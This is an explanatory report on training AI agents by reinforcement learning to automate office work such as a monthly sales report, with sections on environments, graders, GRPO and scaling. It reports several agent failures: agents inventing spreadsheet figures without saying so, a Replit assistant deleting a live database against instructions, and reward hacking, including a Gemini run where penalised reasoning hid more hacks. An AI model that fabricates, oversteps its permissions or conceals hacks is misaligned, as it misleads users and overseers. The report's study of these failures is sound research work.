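# Automating remote knowledge work and systems architecture design with agents trained by reinforcement learning

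## Remote work, systems design and trained agents

Remote work is work that a person can do entirely with a computer and an internet connection, such as bookkeeping, translation, data analysis or software engineering. AI companies are trying to automate it with agents, which are AI models that act on a computer, check the result and act again until the work is finished. They train these agents partly by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and behaviour that scores highly becomes more likely. The work ranges from writing routine documents, such as a monthly report, to systems architecture design, which is planning the parts of a large software system and how they fit together.

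### How much work is remote

The best-known estimate of how many US jobs can be done from home dates from the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, Dingel and Neiman (2020) used worker surveys from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, to exclude every occupation with a feature that clearly rules out working from home, such as daily work outdoors. That left 37 percent of jobs, which paid about 46 percent of wages. Dingel and Neiman call the figure an upper bound because they ignored many features that only make working from home difficult. The figure includes nearly all teachers, for instance, and without them it falls by about six percentage points. For computer and mathematical occupations, which include software architects, the share was 100 percent.

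Later figures depend heavily on what is counted. According to Gallup's *Hybrid Work and Productivity*, roughly half of the US workforce could work remotely in 2026, and 26 percent of that half did so exclusively. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which counts the work people actually do at home, found that 22.4 percent of US workers did some paid work from home in 2025 and 10.5 percent did all of it there.

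Tasks are a more useful unit than occupations for studying automation. Epoch AI, a research institute, had GPT-4o label every job task in O*NET and found that people could do about 34 percent of them remotely, but only about 13 percent of occupations had all five of their most important tasks in that group. The pandemic probably explains part of the gap with the 2020 estimate, because people then accepted remote versions of services they would normally want in person. The labels are also a language model's judgements, with only a small manual check. Still, it is plausible that an agent confined to a computer could do some of the tasks in far more occupations than it could automate completely.

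### Steps, tasks, assignments and jobs

A step is the smallest unit of work, such as running one database query. A task is a group of steps with a checkable end state. An assignment is a complete piece of commissioned work, with a brief, inputs and a deliverable. A job consists of many assignments plus the duties between them, such as answering questions about last week's work or noticing that nobody has ordered a new licence.

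Studies count different units of work, which makes published numbers easy to misread. In O*NET, a task is a regular activity of an occupation, and *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) counts 18,796 of them across 923 occupations. The projects in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) are assignments for which freelancers supplied the original brief, the input files and the work they had delivered. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours.

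AI can change where one task ends and the next begins. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. These are five separate tasks without AI, but the middle three may become one with it, because the person can ask for a report and check only the report. Whether a firm should have AI fetch the data therefore depends on the neighbouring tasks as well as on how well AI fetches data, since stopping to check the data takes extra work.

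### A monthly sales report

For example, a sales manager at a wholesaler might want a report at the start of each month. The manager sends a one-line request for the June figures by noon. The inputs are a customer database, a spreadsheet of regional targets and a month of emails.

| Step | Requirement missing from the brief | What the manager would reject |
|---|---|---|
| Pull June's orders from the database | Leave out test accounts and cancelled orders | A total that includes orders no customer placed |
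| Match orders to the targets | Use the spreadsheet that finance approved, not the newest draft | Correct arithmetic on the wrong targets |
| Search the emails for corrections | Two customers moved to the northern region on 12 June | Regional figures that contradict an agreed change |
| Calculate totals and changes since May | Subtract refunds from the month of the sale, as earlier reports did | A fall in sales that comes only from a new counting rule |
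| Write a page of explanation | Name a cause only where the records support it, and flag missing data | An invented figure, or a plausible cause with nothing behind it |
| Send the report | It shows customers' discounts, so only managers may have it | The right report in the wrong inbox |

Whoever wrote the May report knows most of what is in the middle column without having read it anywhere. A newcomer would learn it by asking, or by getting it wrong once.

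Two of the failures in the table closely resemble ones found in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025), which compared four agent set-ups with 48 human workers on 16 work tasks. One agent could not extract the data from scanned bills, so it filled a spreadsheet with plausible numbers and did not mention the problem. Another had trouble reading the company reports a user had supplied, so it used reports it found on the web instead. Newer models are much stronger than these 2025 agents, but such failures are still hard to guard against because the finished file looks normal.

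### What a systems architect does

Suppose the wholesaler now wants every branch manager to have fresh figures each morning from three databases. This requires systems architecture design, which means choosing a system's parts, their interfaces (the agreed ways they exchange data) and the trade-offs among cost, speed, reliability and ease of change.

The architect begins by gathering requirements, many of them unwritten, such as how old the figures may be, which managers may see which customers, and what the screen should show when one database is down. The architect then makes the design choices. The new system could query all three databases every morning, which is cheap to build but may slow order-taking at a busy hour. It could instead copy the data overnight into a separate store, which costs more and leaves the figures some hours old. If every database exports its orders in one common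 format, the firm can later replace one of them without rebuilding the rest. The architect also records each decision, along with the rejected options and the reasons, so that an engineer two years later can tell which choices were deliberate.

A sales total can be checked against the ledger, but a systems design has no comparable check on the day the architect finishes it, and its faults may surface only when the firm grows or changes. Ordinary code has a milder form of this problem. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* notes that automated tests can verify whether code works, but people still need to review whether it fits the wider requirements of the system.

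### The agent loop

An agent is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. On its own, the model only produces output. Willison (2025) quotes Hannah Moran of Anthropic on what turns it into an agent: "Agents are models using tools in a loop."

For the sales report, the loop might begin with the model receiving the brief and a list of available tools. It requests a database query, which the surrounding software runs, but the query returns an error because the column for order dates has a different name. The model then requests the list of columns, corrects the query and gets 4,100 orders. It continues in this way until it judges the report finished or reaches a limit on time or actions. Anthropic distinguishes this kind of agent from a workflow, in which programmers fix the sequence of steps in advance. If the report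 never changed, a workflow would be better because it is cheaper and more predictable. An agent is useful when something unplanned happens, such as the arrival of the 12 June email.

A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions, and handles retries. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better scaffold. A test score therefore reflects the model and scaffold together, and a company that buys the model alone may not get the reported result.

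An agent can operate almost any program that people use through the screen. The scaffold sends a screenshot, the model outputs a place to click or text to type, and a new screenshot follows. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests this kind of computer use with 369 tasks on real applications. Each task starts from a prepared state of the computer, and a script inspects the result at the end. A second version of OSWorld replaced the first in June 2026.

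Agents can instead issue commands or call program interfaces, which let one program request data or actions from another without a screen. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, agents used programs 93.8 percent of the time, even to make slides and logos, where people worked by eye. This approach is fast, and one short program can process ten thousand orders. But an agent that writes a slide as code will not notice that a chart covers the title unless it displays the finished slide and looks at it, whereas a person dragging the chart into place would see the problem at once.

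### Learning from scored attempts

Training begins with imitation. In the May 2024 interview *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Schulman told Patel that this first stage yields a model that can produce text resembling random web pages. Later training, such as RL, narrows that range towards useful behaviour.

To train an agent on the sales report, developers would build an environment, here a copy of the firm's database, spreadsheet and mailbox. They would also need a grader, which is a program, model or person that scores each attempt. The model then produces the June report many times. Most attempts might include the cancelled orders and score badly, while a few leave them out and score well. A training algorithm makes small changes to the numbers inside the model so that the choices in the better attempts become more likely. Developers repeat this process over a large collection of tasks,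 hoping the model learns habits that carry over to firms that were not in its training.

Reinforcement learning doesn't require anyone to demonstrate the right sequence of actions, which helps because nobody has recorded one for most office work. But some attempts have to succeed at least partly, or there is little to reinforce. The grader also has to distinguish good work from bad. If it checks only that a spreadsheet exists, a spreadsheet of invented numbers gets full marks. Wang and colleagues suspect that rewards of this kind may have encouraged the fabrication they saw. Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task as intended.

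### Capability, reliability and coherence

An agent that can produce a correct sales report may not do so every month. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats this reliability as independent of capability and divides it into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. For example, two agents could each get nine reports in ten right, with one failing only when an order is in a foreign currency and the other failing at random. With the first agent, the manager can give the foreign-currency months to a person. With the second, the manager has to check every report.

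Long tasks are also difficult because the agent has to stay coherent, which means keeping to one goal and its constraints, and maintaining an accurate picture of the work, over many actions. Chen and colleagues describe typical failures of coherence, in which the agent loses track of an earlier decision, declares a half-finished job done or drifts from its goal. In the sales report, an agent might read the email about the northern region, correct the totals, and an hour later write an explanation based on the old regions, though each paragraph could look fine by itself.

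*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) was an early test in which models ran a simulated vending machine business. Each task was easy on its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, turned $500 into an average of about $2,200 over five runs, while the one person who tried it reached $844. In one of the five runs, however, the model treated deliveries as complete before they had arrived, declared the business closed and then tried to contact the FBI about a $2 daily fee. Such breakdowns showed no clear link to when the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, filled up, so more memory alone was unlikely to prevent them.

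Schulman expected training on longer projects to help a great deal, since most training data at the time covered single steps. He also expected other weaknesses to remain, perhaps in taste or in handling ambiguity. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) uses "incoherence" in a separate, statistical sense, to mean the share of a model's error that comes from inconsistency between attempts. An agent that makes the same mistake every month counts as coherent by that measure, even if it loses track of the task halfway through each report.

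### When a job counts as automated

A job counts as automated when the agent's output is acceptable, people do not routinely repair it, the agent's failures cause limited damage and the total cost is lower than before. These conditions apply to the whole job, including the duties between assignments. Most tests are less demanding. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, left out projects that required interaction with other people.

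Their standard for acceptable output is sensible. Human evaluators compare the agent's deliverable with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues had found detailed checklists insufficient because a deliverable could satisfy the items and still fall short of professional standards. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update on the same test, also uses acceptance by a paying client as its standard. But the rate is an average over many different projects, so the wholesaler cannot use it to predict whether one particular report will be right twelve months in a row.

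Work that appears automated often still needs people to fix the output. A whole job is better classed as automated when nobody regularly has to do this, even if someone checks the results, since managers also read reports from people. Demirer and colleagues apply a stricter test to individual steps, calling a step automated only if no person checks its output before the next step begins, and augmented if someone does. Among the workers whom Wang and colleagues recorded in 2025, those who used AI for single steps worked 24.3 percent faster than those without it. Those who handed over entire tasks were 17.7 percent slower, partly because they spent time checking and debugging. They may also have been less expert, so the tools may not account for the whole difference.

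Damage needs its own limit because rare failures barely affect an average. Rabanser and colleagues cite an incident in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time may still cause a catastrophe in the other one percent. The wholesaler can reduce the potential damage by giving the agent read-only access to the database and holding the finished report as a draft until a person releases it.

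That last precaution takes someone's time, which should be included in the cost. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, the human workers charged an average of $24.79 per task, against an estimated $2.39 for the more expensive of the two agents whose costs were estimated. If a manager on $60 an hour spends twenty minutes more checking the agent's report than checking a person's, the saving drops from $22.40 to $2.40, not counting the cost of any mistakes.

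## Turning office work into something an agent can be trained on

Before developers can use reinforcement learning to train an agent to prepare the wholesaler's sales report, they have to turn the work into a task that a model can attempt thousands of times and a computer can score. They copy the workplace, write tasks to do in the copy, build a grader, run many attempts and update the model.

### Copying the workplace

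Training takes place in a copy of the work environment, because it would be unwise to let an untrained agent practise on a company's live order database. For the sales report, the copy would hold a database of invented orders (some cancelled, some from test accounts), two versions of the targets spreadsheet and a month of emails, including the one about the customers who moved region on 12 June. Every attempt starts from the same saved state.

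The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), from the company Shanghai Qiji Zhifeng, gives a similar example, in which the agent has to open a workbook of invoices and export a PDF with the overdue ones highlighted. The developers package the request with the workbook, the spreadsheet application, the setup commands and the requirements for judging the PDF. Their software records every observation and action, and can keep the finished workspace open until the grader has inspected it.

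Office work also involves people who change their minds. *Cowork-Gym* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a simulated user with a private goal, limited knowledge and permission to edit the shared files. After reading a first analysis, this user may replace the source table, and the agent then has to reread its inputs and redo the dependent work. In the sales report, a simulated manager could upload finance's approved targets halfway through. The user's private information, the reference solution and the grader are stored outside the part of the computer that the agent can reach, because otherwise training could reward the agent for opening the answer file.

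Many copies are poor. For Epoch AI, Barber and Denain gathered views from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI labs. One lab researcher complained that many environments are buggy AI-written websites that are useless for training.

### Writing the task and the grader

A task consists of an instruction and a grader. One copied spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks. The wholesaler's copy could support tasks for the June report, the July report and a June report with a missing target. Without that variety, an agent could memorise the June answer.

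The grader for the June report might check its totals, sources and format. A program recalculates sales by region from the database, leaving out the cancelled orders, and compares the results with the submitted spreadsheet. It also confirms that the targets come from finance's file, and a language model judges whether the emails support each stated cause. Finally, the program checks that the file opens, has the expected sheets and fits the explanation on one page.

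The format check needs images of the document as well as its data. In *Agent-R²* (2026), which trained a small model to produce office documents, the grader receives each spreadsheet as recalculated values, formulas and page images. The formulas show whether the agent typed in a total by hand, and the images show whether a chart covers the title.

Zou and colleagues combine their checks into a weighted score, but cap that score if the agent breaks a red-line rule. For example, a report with an invented sales figure could score at most 0.2, however good its formatting. Before using a grader, they also test it on a correct solution, an untouched workspace and deliberately faulty results, and they reject the environment if the grader cannot tell these apart.

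Sometimes a grader has to operate the software to find evidence that the recorded screenshots cannot show. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains a grader to do this after the agent has finished. But graders remain a bottleneck. *OSReward* (2026) points out that the standard test environments for computer use rely on a hand-written check for each task, and that many real tasks have no checkable outcome.

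### How scored attempts change the model

Reinforcement learning rarely starts from scratch, because the agent has to succeed on at least some attempts. *How to fully automate software engineering* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) recommends training first on records of professionals at work. The NorthCUA developers trained first on examples covering more than four million interface steps, then on a smaller set of complete workflows that had passed their checks, before using reinforcement learning.

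For that last stage, they and the developers of Agent-R² used group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. The "policy" is the model's way of choosing actions. The model attempts one task several times, and the algorithm gives each attempt an advantage, which measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group:

*A* = (*r* − *m*) / *s*

Here *r* is the attempt's reward, *m* is the group's mean reward, and *s* is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures how far they spread around the mean.

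Suppose the model writes the June report eight times. Two reports pass and get a reward of 1, and six fail and get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. A passing report gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43 = +1.73, and a failing one gets −0.25 / 0.43 = −0.58. The algorithm makes the choices in the two passing attempts more likely and those in the six failures less likely, in proportion to the advantages. It also limits how much one update can change the model.

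Rarer results count for more, so if only one report in eight passes, its advantage rises to +2.65. But if all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from that group. If each report has a 25 percent chance of passing, about one group in ten has eight identical results. With a 1 percent chance, 92 percent of groups do, and the computing time used on them is wasted.

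Developers therefore choose tasks by difficulty. Several people told Barber and Denain that they want a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 percent, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested that developers might drop a task once the model passes it about 70 percent of the time. The NorthCUA developers kept tasks on which trial attempts produced different outcomes.

A weakness of the basic method is that it gives every step in an attempt the same advantage. If an agent pulls the right orders and assigns the refunds correctly but then fails by using the draft targets, the update discourages all three choices. Over many attempts, training should still favor the good choices because they appear more often in the passes, but longer tasks require more attempts to distinguish good choices from bad ones.

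### Why long tasks are costly to learn from

Information theory puts a limit on how much a single result can teach. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. If an attempt passes with probability *p*, its result carries on average

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits. This comes to 1 bit at a 50 percent pass rate, 0.81 at 25 percent and 0.08 at 1 percent. At 1 percent, a pass would be a surprise worth 6.6 bits, but it comes only once in a hundred attempts, and each of the expected failures adds almost nothing.

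An agent gets only one result per attempt, however long the attempt is. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares this with learning to predict text, where a model is given the correct next token (a word or part of one) after every guess. That provides at most about 16 bits of information per token early in training and, by Ord's estimate, about 3 for most of it. A pass/fail task with 10,000 tokens of reasoning and actions provides at most one bit in total. Ord guessed that a 2025 model needed a million tokens for tasks that took a skilled person about an hour and a half. At that length, a pass/fail task would provide roughly a millionth as much information per unit of computing as text prediction.

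Ord infers that reinforcement learning will improve the skills companies train for but few others, so a better score on a trained task will be weaker evidence of ability on untrained ones. If so, a model that practises sales reports might not get much better at planning stock. The formula also gives 0.08 bits at a 99 percent pass rate, so an agent that almost always gets the report right learns as little per attempt as one that almost always gets it wrong. This is a problem for a firm that needs the report to be right every time.

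Ord's figures are upper limits, as the essay acknowledges, and a model may learn less from either kind of training. Some bits are also more useful than others. It is nearly always worth knowing whether the report was right, but rarely worth knowing the exact wording of a hasty web comment. This probably weakens the argument a good deal, because a model that has already learned most of the needed skills from text may need few bits to start using them in the right order. The claim about breadth is harder to dismiss.

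One reply is to give intermediate rewards. Suppose all eight reports fail overall, but four pass one of the grader's three checks and four pass two. A pass/fail grader would give every report zero. With partial scores of one third and two thirds, the advantages are −1 and +1, and the model can learn. Ord accepts that finer scores could carry more information but doubts that a model could learn more than a few useful bits from each. Partial scores can also teach an agent to earn easy marks for format while getting the totals wrong.

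Developers can also start the agent on easier tasks. It could first write the report from orders that someone had already extracted, and later do the extraction too. For tasks that ordinary attempts did not solve, the NorthCUA developers saved the software's state at verified milestones so that new attempts could continue from there. They did this to collect demonstrations for the model to imitate. In RL, the same method would leave fewer steps between a choice and its result.

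The third approach is to give credit for single steps. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) explains that when a task has many dependent steps, it is difficult to tell which earlier decisions contributed to the result. On-policy distillation, which Zou and colleagues use as an optional stage, can help. The model makes its own attempt, and a teacher model supplies a target for each token in that attempt. This makes the training signal almost as dense as in text prediction, though only as good as the teacher. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) combines GRPO with training on individual actions that a checking program has corrected. *CoworkEnv* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of processing rewards and assigning credit in simulated offices. Rewards rose during training, but the paper calls this evidence preliminary, and it is not yet clear which approach works best for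 office work.

### Where the tasks come from

People who know an occupation can write tasks for it. A former sales analyst, for example, would know to include a draft spreadsheet that looks newer than the approved one. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, report that AI labs hire finance professionals, doctors and lawyers through contractor firms, usually for at least a quarter, to design tasks, write expected solutions and specify how to score them. The hard part is managing many such experts. One researcher who spoke to Barber and Denain asked how a lab could be sure that its contractors were not just using language models.

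Language models can also produce the tasks at much greater scale. Zou and colleagues generated 64,900 environments in 14 areas of work. One agent builds the workspace, another builds the grader, and a third runs the result and sends faults back for repair. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar system covering 11 industries and 12 types of task. Its developers turned to generated tasks because real office work is confidential and human demonstrations do not scale to hundreds of occupations. But a generated office contains only the unwritten rules its generator included, so it may lack rules such as the wholesaler's way of counting refunds.

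Recorded work is more realistic, but outside software, little of it comes with a usable grader. Kourabi and Patel describe a software project that started with 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub. It kept only those with tests that failed before the change and passed after it, applied other filters, and ended with 21,336 tasks, less than 5 percent of the original set. A finished sales report has no such tests. Companies whose products people already use for work can draw on user data, and researchers have begun turning recorded screen sessions into training environments where a program determines the reward by checking the software's state.

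*The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) proposes another source of tasks, called replication training. The model receives a detailed specification and has to build a program that behaves exactly like an existing one. Developers can grade the result by running both programs on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. The main appeal is that this method could supply a large number of tasks. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who founded the environment company Mechanize, estimate that using as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for text training would require tasks equivalent to about 10,000 years of human work. The 600,000 mathematics problems used to train DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, were equivalent to about six years.

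They expect such tasks to teach careful reading, recovery from mistakes and steady performance over projects that would take people months. They concede that good tests are hard to write, that ordinary engineering rarely involves exact copying and that the method probably won't automate all labour by itself. It seems especially limited for systems architecture. The specification already states what the program must do, so the model practises building to requirements but gets little practice in finding out what the branch managers need.

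### What training costs and what it has achieved

A copy of a website costs about $20,000, according to Kourabi and Patel, who report that OpenAI bought hundreds. One person told Barber and Denain that a detailed replica of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack costs around $300,000. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each, and exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five. Investors are still funding new suppliers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*, reported one such investment in October 2026.

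Running an agent's attempts at a task can cost more than writing the task. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) assumed 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, or $480 per task in one training run. If developers use the task in five runs, the total is $2,400. The paper concluded that labs would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task, because cheap tasks would waste expensive compute.

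There are reasons to discount this forecast. Mechanize sells carefully built environments. The $15 figure was the retail price of one model's output, so the cost to a lab could be much lower. Most prices later reported to Barber and Denain were below the forecast. Most of the office-work training published in the second half of 2026 uses generated tasks, but this is weak evidence of what the largest labs buy, since they rarely disclose it.

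A narrow agent can be cheap to train. *How to Train Your Agent* (Corbitt) describes an assistant that answers questions from a mailbox, which took about $80 of computing and one week of engineering. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) applied large-scale RL to an open model for broader work in finance, law, consulting and operations. In the company's own tests, the resulting model costs $0.13 per task and scores within three points of Claude Opus 5.5, which costs $6.96 per task.

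| Training | What the result includes | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| *NorthCUA Technical Report* | Demonstrations of long workflows and RL | Gains on desktop and web tasks at all three model sizes |
| Zou and colleagues | Demonstrations, RL and distillation together | Average gains of 8.7, 6.4 and 4.1 points for three models on six benchmarks |
| Paper Instruments | RL on professional documents | Average gain of 4.1 points on six benchmarks |
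| Corbitt | RL on email questions | 96 percent correct, against 90 percent for OpenAI's o3 |

Developers reported all these results on their own systems. The average gains on broad benchmarks are modest, but the starting models were already capable and had probably gone through some reinforcement learning, so the gains do not measure the method's total contribution. Corbitt's assistant beat a much larger model of its time at one job in one kind of mailbox, the sort of narrow success that Ord's argument would predict.

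### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is common in bug-fixing tasks. Developers give an agent an old version of a program and ask it to fix a bug, and a grader runs tests to check whether the bug is gone. If the copied project still contains its later history, the agent can find and copy the fix that a programmer eventually wrote. The tests pass, the attempt earns full reward, and the training update makes the agent more likely to search the history next time. This habit won't help in real use, where nobody has written the fix yet.

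The sales report task could have the same flaw. If the copied mailbox includes the finished June report that someone sent in July, the agent can copy the totals from it and get full marks for them without opening the database. People who build environments told Barber and Denain that resistance to such exploits is the most important sign of quality, and that making a grader resistant takes many rounds of testing.

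The model does not need to know how the grader works. Prime Intellect, a company that hosts open training environments, set up an experiment in which the model had to write sentences under visible rules, such as a fixed number of sentences. The training score also included a hidden reward for using a particular word:

score = (1 − *w*) × visible + *w* × hidden

Suppose *w* is 0.3 and forcing the word in lowers the visible score from 1 to 0.8. An attempt without the word scores 0.70, while one with it scores 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.86. Once a few attempts include the word by chance, they score higher in the group comparison, and the model can learn to include it even though this makes it worse at the visible task.

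Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can read it to find hacks, but penalising what they find there is risky. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, but solutions with features typical of hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

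In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. The penalty is therefore probably why the model stopped mentioning them in the other run, although Google studied only a small run that was not part of any released model. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. In the wholesaler's training environment, deleting the finished June report from the mailbox would be safer than marking the agent down for mentioning that it had found the report.

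## How far more training reaches work without a clear right answer

Some of the wholesaler's report has a right answer, such as June's total for the northern region. The page of explanation has no clear right answer, because it depends on judgment. An analyst might have to decide, for example, whether the manager should hear first about a competitor's price cut, two customers' delayed orders or a salesperson's departure. Developers know how to train an agent on the totals, but it is less clear whether more of that training also improves the explanation, or whether they can train the agent on the explanation directly.

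### What more computing buys

The most detailed public evidence on how results grow with RL computing comes from mathematics. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing training methods (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). They set aside 1,000 problems from the training collection and had the model attempt each one 16 times at regular intervals. The average pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

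*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*M* / *C*)^*B*)

Here *R* is the pass rate after an amount *C* of computing, *R*₀ is the starting rate, and *A* is the ceiling. *M* is the amount of computing needed to reach half of the total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve climbs.

Suppose a model starts at 20 percent with a ceiling of 60 percent, *M* is 1,000 GPU-hours and *B* is 2. It reaches 40 percent after 1,000 GPU-hours, 52 percent after 2,000, 57.6 percent after 4,000 and 59.4 percent after 8,000. The last doubling uses as many GPU-hours as all the earlier training together and adds less than two points.

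The curve is useful because a lab can fit it early in a run. Khatri and colleagues fitted one to the first half of a 100,000-hour run, and it closely predicted the second half. They also found that training methods have different ceilings. In one set-up, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write longer solutions also raised the ceiling, though it slowed early progress. Many other popular adjustments mainly changed how fast a model approached its ceiling. A larger model overtook the smaller one's results with a sixth of the RL computing, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) ranks model size as the most effective of the four scaling methods it lists.

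Each curve describes one model trained on one collection of problems, and the 1,000 problems set aside for testing came from the same collection. Scores on a separate mathematics competition also rose. But when Khatri and colleagues used few problems per update, scores on outside tests stalled while the pass rate on the set-aside problems kept improving. They got similar curves when they trained on mathematics and code together, but left agents that act over many steps to later work. Their experiments don't establish whether an agent learning to write sales reports would follow a similar curve.

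### Whether the gains will slow

Labs could expand reinforcement learning (RL) quickly at first because it used so little of their computing. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early 2025 reasoning model, used 3.75 percent as much computing for RL as for learning from text. Ten times as much RL would have raised the total by only about a third. Once RL uses as much computing as text training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. OpenAI increased its RL computing more than tenfold between two successive reasoning models, o1 and o3, and xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. Labs cannot sustain many more increases of that size, so some forecasters expected a burst of progress followed by a slowdown.

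Progress sped up only modestly at first. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) had thought that much more RL might produce a very large jump in programming ability that year. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* instead reports progress perhaps 50 percent faster than the historical rate, measured by the length of task that models could complete.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes a study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR saw no strong diminishing returns and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

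One explanation is that labs keep finding better methods. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, less than outsiders had typically estimated. Kaplan still called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find better methods.

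This weakens the argument based on RL's growing share of computing. That argument assumes a fixed method, but a lab that changes its method, model or tasks moves to a new curve, possibly with a higher ceiling. The new curve may not rise for every kind of work, however. METR's estimate and Kaplan's statement both concern overall capabilities, and most measures of overall capabilities rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers.

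### From checkable tasks to judgement

Epoch AI looked for acceleration in several measures of AI capability and found it in three, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. Labs have trained hardest on these subjects, partly because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up on work whose answers are harder to check.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found a similar gap inside the leading companies in early 2026. Where progress was easy to verify, agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks. For example, they could rebuild complex programs without seeing the source code in MirrorCode, a test METR developed with Epoch AI. They did significantly worse on tasks that required strategic judgement. MirrorCode closely resembles the replication training that Mechanize had proposed a year earlier as a route to broad ability.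 Outsiders do not know how much replication training the labs have used, so the agents' weak strategic judgement is only suggestive evidence that this training fails to carry over to such tasks.

When METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 an open-ended research task, the model focused on the wrong measures of success and gave priority to the wrong information. An agent with the same weakness could get every figure in the sales report right and explain a small change in average order size very well, but barely mention that the largest customer has left. By November, METR (2026) rated Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above another recent model, Fable 5.1, but limited that conclusion to verifiable tasks.

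Later the same month, METR published its broadest attempt yet to measure judgement, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It included tasks whose results a program cannot score. In one, models had to design an evaluation of AI systems that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff scored the designs. This tests much of what a senior employee does, including choosing a question worth answering and anticipating what would make the answer misleading.

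Press accounts of the result differ. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's employees found none of the designs useful. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the narrower finding that none was good enough for METR to use. Both also quote METR's ratings, which put newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". The ratings are a better guide than either paraphrase. They suggest that models improved within a year to about the minimum standard, but still fall some way short of producing work that METR would adopt.

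In another of the November tasks, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had already tested models on Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a collection of rated conceptual arguments, including in its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (2026). Scoring arguments is a cleaner test than designing an evaluation because the model doesn't have to produce anything, so a poor result points to weak judgement rather than a failure somewhere in a long project. But the test depends on good human ratings, and philosophers disagree a lot. METR also has few judgement tasks, and Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such work is much harder to study and especially to quantify.

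*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests a similar skill on research plans. A model reads two proposals for AI safety research and picks the better one. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 percent of the time, against an estimated 77 percent for humans. Random guessing would average 50 percent, but with so few pairs it could easily score ten points higher or lower. The best model's result is therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, though the gap between it and the human estimate is probably not due to chance.

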